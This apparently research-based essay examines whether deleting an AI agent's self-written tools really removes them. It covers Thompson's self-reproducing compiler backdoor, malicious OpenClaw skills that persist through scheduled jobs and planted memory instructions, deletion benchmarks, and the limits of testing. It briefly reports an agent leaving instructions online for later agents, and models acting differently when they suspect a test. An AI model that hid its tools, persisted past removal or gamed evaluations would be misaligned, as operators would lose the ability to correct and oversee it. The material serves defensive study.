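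None of those apps had to do anything unusual to leave the data behind. It remained because several components each kept something about an app, and some didn't clear it when the app was removed. Agent systems have the same structure, with a library, a memory, a search index and often a scheduler, and few have an uninstaller as thorough as Android's.

Permissions could be the most awkward thing a deleted tool leaves behind. Suppose the accounts department had approved the invoice tool by name, so that it could change supplier records without further approval. If the operator deleted the tool but not the approval, and the agent later saved a new tool under the same name, the new tool might inherit the old one's permission. Whether this happens depends on the product, but the operator should check for leftover approvals as well as files.

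### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes a program that survives even after someone removes every trace of it from the source code. His example was a compiler, the program that translates the code people write into a form a computer can run. Compilers are programs too, so developers usually translate each new version with the previous one.

Thompson imagined someone making two secret changes to a compiler. The first inserts a backdoor into the system's login program whenever the compiler translates it. The second adds both changes again whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself. The person then restores the compiler's original source code, so anyone who reads it finds nothing wrong. But the only compiler available to translate that code is the altered one, so every new version has the secret changes too.

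Deleting the login program and rebuilding it from clean code doesn't remove the backdoor, because the compiler puts it back each time. Rebuilding the compiler from its own clean code doesn't help either. The owner has to start with a compiler that doesn't descend from the altered one.

This applies to agents when one tool helps to write another. In a mild example from Shang and colleagues, an agent used a flawed Git skill in writing two more skills. A closer match is a skill whose purpose is to produce other skills, such as Tao and colleagues' revision procedure. If a procedure like that had a fault, such as never testing tools on unusual input, the agent would keep producing tools with the same weakness no matter how many the operator deleted. The operator would first have to replace the procedure, and write the replacement without its help.

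Thompson's compiler differs from an agent's faulty skill in two large ways. The compiler copies the changes exactly every time, whereas a language model with a faulty skill in its prompt may or may not repeat the fault. Thompson's point was also that reading the source code gives no protection, because the changes aren't in it. Most skills are text that a person can read, so a careful reviewer has a chance of finding the problem.

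The second difference no longer holds if a developer has trained the model on records of the tool, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a reviewer reads a skill. As with the compiler, the remedy would be to restore a version of the model from before the training.

### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

The closest parallel to self-written tools in the malware record is a series of attacks on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. Users can download skills written by strangers from a marketplace called ClawHub. These skills have the same general form as those an agent writes for itself, and they run with the agent's access to the user's files, passwords and accounts.

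Malicious skills appeared within weeks of the launch. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites one early analysis in which about 17% of the skills examined were malicious. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 1,184 compromised skills in one campaign against a large skill marketplace that February. It also describes a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

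Some of the early OpenClaw skills set up a scheduled job on the user's computer. According to Unit 42, this job kept the connection to the attackers' server working even after the user had removed the skill. The job was stored in the computer's scheduler, outside the agent's skill folder, so a complete removal had to include it too. A server from the early campaigns was still active more than three months after researchers first exposed it, so a leftover job could still have connected to it.

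According to Li, Wu and colleagues, a malicious skill can also outlast its removal by changing the agent's memory or configuration files. For example, it could leave an instruction to trust a certain website, which the agent would still read in later sessions after the skill was removed. The public evidence is stronger for the scheduled jobs, because Unit 42 reports them from real attacks, while Li, Wu and colleagues include memory changes as one of seven categories of threat in their analysis.

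The invoice case has both kinds of residue, in the nightly job and the memory note, without any attacker. The most useful lesson for operators from OpenClaw is probably that the attackers hid things using features that a helpful agent also uses. A cleanup that covers only the skill folder will therefore fail in the same way after an honest mistake as after an attack.

After Unit 42 reported five malicious skills that ClawHub's scanners had failed to block, OpenClaw deleted all five from the marketplace and banned the accounts behind them. Deleting a skill stops new downloads, but doesn't in itself remove copies that people have already installed, or retrieve any passwords those copies have sent out. The July campaign collected login keys for servers and cloud accounts, and the only remedy is to replace them.

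One of the five skills offered financial advice and fetched its list of recommended products from the publisher's server every time the agent used it, so the publisher could change what the agent recommended without changing the skill. A similar design would complicate rollback for a self-written tool. If the invoice tool read its matching rules from a shared online document, restoring Monday's copy of the tool would leave the current rules in place.

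### Where the comparison breaks down

Malware is harder to remove than most self-written tools in one respect, because its authors choose hiding places, block updates and try to fool detection software. The invoice tool has no such defenses. Copies of it exist because ordinary products keep transcripts, archives and backups for users' convenience, mostly in documented places. A search that would miss Firestarter might well find all of these copies, so the survival figures for QSnatch would be a poor guide to how long a deleted tool is likely to last.

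That assumes the agent isn't trying to keep the tool. One of the agents AISI tested in July 2026 left instructions on a public website, and later agents used them. An agent that did this regularly would be more like malware, and its operator would have good reason to follow the advice for compromised firewalls and rebuild everything from outside.

In another respect, malware is the easier case, because its author is usually outside the infected system. The owner of a camera can remove Mirai and change the password without losing anything, and the people behind it then have to find another way in. The model that wrote the invoice tool is part of the system the operator is cleaning, and the operator wants it to keep working there. An operator who stops the agent from writing tools also loses the good ones.

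Having the tools' author inside the system does have some advantages. The accounts department can pause the agent, read its logs, remove its access to the supplier records or switch to a different model. The owner of a camera infected with Mirai can't do any of that to the people who run the malware.

Malware is also easier to remove when many devices have the same infection. QSnatch had infected 62,000 devices, so it was worthwhile for QNAP to write a removal tool and for two governments to publish file fingerprints that identify it. A tool that an agent wrote for itself may exist at only one company, so no antivirus program will recognize it and no outside agency will publish removal instructions. The operator has to rely on the agent's own logs, which may be incomplete.

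Rebuilding an agent also loses more than rebuilding a firewall does. A firewall's owner wants nothing that the intruder added, so wiping the device loses only settings that the owner can enter again. An agent's skill library mixes good and bad tools by the same author, so wiping it removes both. As with the sandbox images described earlier, a copy old enough to be free of the bad tool may also lack recent repairs.

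The last difference is that, for an agent, a good enough description of a tool may serve as well as its code. The agents in *OBLIVION* rebuilt withdrawn skills from transcripts and notes, whereas a written description of Mirai can't infect a camera. If someone in accounts writes a careful report on how the faulty tool matched invoices and files it in a folder the agent can read, the report becomes residue.

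## How can anyone tell whether an undo has worked?

After Friday's cleanup, somebody in the accounts department has to decide whether the agent can go back to work. There are three things they can check:

- whether the deleted tool is gone from storage;
- whether the restored system matches the checkpoint;
- whether the agent can still do what the operator wanted to remove.

An undo can pass one of these checks and fail another.

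### Checking storage and state

Looking in storage is quick and gives a definite answer, but only about the places checked. If the invoice tool's folder is gone from the skill library, the agent can't load the tool from there. The memory system mem0 would pass a check that skipped its history table, which still holds the deleted text.

Comparing the whole state with a checkpoint can turn up leftovers that nobody thought to look for, such as a scheduled job that didn't exist on Sunday. But someone has to decide what counts as the state, and a match covers only what they included. In their Git tests, Waghmare and Sufi compared the branch, the staged changes, the working files and any signs of an unfinished merge. They acknowledged leaving out Git's log of where each branch used to point and any saved versions that no branch includes anymore. Programmers look there to recover a deleted commit,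 so a repository could match its checkpoint by this standard and still contain the whole invoice tool.

Some state is stored outside files. The server that runs a model may keep the model's intermediate calculations for a conversation to avoid repeating them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an audit of seven families of open models in which the system had abandoned one line of work and removed its text from the request. In 25 of 63 cases, the leftover calculations still changed what the paper calls a protected decision, although a comparison of the files and the conversation would have found nothing wrong. This can happen only if the server keeps the calculations after the system abandons the work, so, according to the paper, it should happen mainly in long sessions.

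Testing the agent's behavior is the most direct way to learn what the operator wants to know. If the agent still shows the ability, the result is hard to dispute, especially under a standard like that of Shan and colleagues, who counted a skill as rebuilt only if it had an observable effect. Failure to show the ability is much weaker evidence that it is gone, because the agent may have missed a surviving note or misread the question. Two benchmarks from October 2026 show how much these possibilities can differ.

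### An agent that never saw the secret

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested deletion by giving each agent a twin. They invented a set of users, each with a secret code, and put every agent through the same steps:

1. The agent's memory received a message containing the code, along with ordinary background messages.
2. The system combined the messages into a summary.
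3. The system deleted the original message and confirmed that it was gone.
4. A tester asked the agent for the code.

The twin went through the same steps with a neutral message in place of the secret one. Both agents had the same model, background messages and question, and only an exact answer counted. If Rec is the share of codes an agent recovered, the effect of having once seen the secret is

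ΔRec = Rec(saw it, then deleted) − Rec(never saw it)

With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a single direct question recovered 68% of 200 codes. It recovered 64% of another 200 codes, which were built from templates and vocabulary that the researchers had held back. The twins recovered none in either set. The storage check had passed every time.

The surviving summary was the source. When the memory held only separate messages and no summary, Qwen recovered nothing after the deletion.

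Saleh and colleagues also tested whether an agent needs a complete surviving copy. They used codes made of a region, a word and a number, stored the three parts in separate records, and gave the model the rule for joining them. They confirmed that the full code appeared in none of the 1,248 memory states they had prepared this way. The models still put most of the codes back together:

| Model | Recovered from the summary | Recovered from separate parts | Recovered by the twin |
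|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% / 64.0% | 81.7% / 61.5% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.5% / 49.0% | 99.0% / 85.6% | 0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 75.0% / 72.5% | 92.3% / 92.3% | 0% |

In each pair, the second figure is for the codes built from held-back templates. The summary column isn't a ranking of the models, because Saleh and colleagues adjusted the question format for Mistral and Phi-3.

When the number was left out of memory, no model produced a full code, but each still revealed the region and the word in about two-thirds of cases or more. A test that checks only for the complete code would have counted all of those cases as successful deletions. For a tool, the equivalent might be an agent that has lost the script but can still identify which fields to compare.

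The researchers made the adjustment for Mistral and Phi-3 because both had originally scored zero. The instructions told the model to put its answer in one part of the reply, but the scoring program checked another. Qwen mostly put its answer in the part the program checked anyway. The researchers hadn't kept the original replies, so they repeated the test with the same faulty instructions. This time, 148 of Mistral's 200 replies and 150 of Phi-3's contained the secret, and the program still gave both models zero. An operator who relied on such a script would have concluded that the deletion had worked perfectly.

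They also tried two remedies. The first removed every summary that drew on the deleted message and rebuilt it from the remaining messages, which reduced recovery to zero. As with MEMOREPAIR, this depended on a complete record of which items came from which. The second was a filter that stopped the agent from saving the exact code again. It blocked every attempt, but the agent still revealed 73.5% of the first set of codes under a longer series of questions, and 68% when asked again in a new session. By the same logic, preventing an agent from saving a rebuilt tool wouldn't remove the material it had used to rebuild it.

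Asking more than one question added little. Across all the tests, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came on the first question, and questioners trained by reinforcement learning did no better than a fixed script. If that holds for other systems, a short test would catch most leftovers of this kind.

I wouldn't use the 68% as an estimate of how often deletion fails in real products. The summaries copied the messages word for word, so the secret was certain to survive, and the test mostly measured whether a small model would report it correctly. The study had no comparison agent whose secret was left undeleted, so we can't tell how much deletion reduced recall. The twins are more useful because they never produced a code, which means the recovered codes must have come from the original message.

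### When the assistant can't answer but the memory can

In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied secrets that a reader can work out from other messages. They designed 456 such secrets across 15 fictional conversations, which average 2,893 messages and cover one to three months. Each secret is stated outright, and about eight ordinary messages also imply it in various combinations.

In one example, a user's company has hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's chief financial officer. No single ordinary message contains this fact, but one names the firm, another its owner, another the owner's husband, and another the husband's job.

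Let D be the messages that state the secret outright, and let each S be a smallest combination of other messages that implies it. A set of deletions X removes the secret only if

D ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

The deletions must include every outright statement and at least one message from every combination. A secret has nearly 16 combinations on average, but they overlap, so about three well-chosen deletions usually break them all, and five always do.

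Zhang and colleagues tried three deletion procedures:

- **Statement only:** delete the messages that state the secret, and everything the system derived from them.
- **Search:** also search the memory using the user's deletion request, and delete the ten closest matches.
- **Search and judgment:** also find the 20 closest matches, and have a language model choose ten to delete.

They then asked a multiple-choice question about the secret in two ways. In the first, the assistant searched its own memory as it normally would. In the second, the researchers gave the same model every surviving item that came from the relevant messages. The ranges below cover five memory designs, each with four models:

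| Deletion procedure | Revealed in ordinary use | Recoverable from the store |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48–96% | 94–100% |
| Statement only | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| Search | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| Search and judgment | 4–33% | 39–76% |

In the most extreme case, the assistant revealed 4.2% of the secrets in ordinary use, but 54.2% were still recoverable. Anyone who tested it by talking to it would have thought the cleanup was nearly perfect.

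In all 20 combinations of memory and model, ordinary use missed a larger share of the recoverable secrets after the most thorough cleanup than before any deletion. This is probably because the cleanup and the test rely on the same search. The cleanup removes what the search finds easily, and a later question tends to miss what the cleanup missed. In the invoice case, a search for "invoice matching" would find the note about how to match invoices but could easily miss a message saying that one supplier reuses its reference numbers every January. A test question in similar words could easily miss that message too.

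Deleting more of what the search found didn't help much. On a subset of 144 secrets, with DeepSeek as the model and a memory that stores every message separately, 52.1% were recoverable after the standard ten deletions. Deleting all 20 matches lowered the share only to 50.7%, and nearly all the extra messages deleted were unrelated. Letting the model choose its ten from 60 matches lowered it to 39.6%. Secrets like the one about the officer's wife were the hardest to remove, because the messages behind them share names with the deletion request but few other words. A second tool that uses the same matching rule under a different name would be hard to find for a similar reason.

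The controls were good here too. Qwen3.8-Flash, the one model checked, recovered no secrets from the question alone, the single most helpful message, or a conversation without any of the relevant messages.

However, Zhang and colleagues wrote every secret so that it would leave a trail, and real secrets may leave shorter ones or none. The second way of asking also gives the model exactly the right items, which an ordinary user couldn't do, so it measures what can still be worked out from the memory, not what somebody is likely to get out of it. An operator would struggle to repeat this measurement for the invoice tool, since nobody has a list of every message from which the agent could work out the method.

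### Why a tool is harder to test than a secret

Both benchmarks test facts, which makes the comparison simple. An agent can't guess an invented code, so the twin scores zero and any correct answer points to residue. But an agent that never had the invoice tool may still be able to write it, as Live-SWE-agent did with its editing and search tools in task after task. If the accounts agent matches invoices correctly after the deletion, we can't tell from the result whether it used a leftover or wrote the tool from scratch.

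Only a comparison with an agent that never had the tool can separate the two:

residue's contribution = success after deletion − success of an agent that never had the tool

Suppose the accounts agent matches 16 of 20 test batches correctly after the deletion. If its twin matches 15, the leftovers contribute very little, and withdrawing access to the supplier records would achieve more than searching again for leftovers. If the twin matches only four, the cleanup has probably missed something important.

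The subtraction can also miss residue. If the task is easy enough for both agents to match all 20 batches, the difference is zero even if one of them copied the old script from a transcript.

No published study seems to compare an agent whose tool has been deleted with one that never had it. The *OBLIVION* tests didn't include an agent that had never had the withdrawn skill. Guo and colleagues recorded what models write about a topic without seeing the expert's skill, but they didn't delete a skill from an agent that had used it.

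The closest work is *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to find out which skills a model no longer needs. For each of 1,251 public skills, a language model wrote a task that called for the skill's content without giving it away. Four models then tried the tasks with and without the skills. Wang and colleagues counted a model as no longer needing a skill if the model scored at least 80% without it and the skill had clearly helped at least one of the other models.

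That condition mattered because nearly half of the high scores came from tasks where the skill hadn't clearly helped any other model. Those tasks may simply have been easy. For 37% of the skills, at least two of the four models also gave opposite results, so an operator who switches the accounts agent to a new model would have to test it again.

Scores also depended heavily on the choice of task. When a model repeated the same task, reliability was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it fell to 0.41 when a second task was used to test the same skill. Testing the accounts agent on several kinds of invoices should therefore reveal more than running the same batch several times.

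Wang and colleagues then took 18 skills that one model seemed not to need and deleted them from the SkillsBench tasks that used them. The average score across the benchmark hardly changed, while deleting every skill lowered it by 19.1 points. This suggests that deleting those 18 skills would do little to contain that agent. The evidence is weak, since the deletions affected only 17 of the 81 tasks, and a loss of up to about 11 points on those tasks could have gone unnoticed.

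But none of the agents that worked without a skill in these experiments had ever used it, so the study measures what a model can do unaided. It can't measure the residue left when an agent has used a skill, taken notes on it and then lost it.

*Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) does use matched tests, but for a different purpose. It covers cases where developers trim a skill's instructions because a newer model performs just as well without them. In its example, a skill lets an agent stream video from a living-room camera. The test keeps the request the same and varies only whether the agent has consent, to check whether the shortened skill still prevents unauthorized streaming. The paper's point applies to any check on a deletion, because a test that never exercises what was removed can't show whether the removal worked.

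A proper twin would also be hard to make for an agent already at work. It would need the same week of invoices, corrections and conversations as the accounts agent, but not the faulty tool. Sunday's checkpoint is the closest thing the department has, but an agent restored from it would lack everything the original had learned since then.

Even a well-matched test can mislead if the model suspects it is a test and behaves differently. Based on pre-release tests of models, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.
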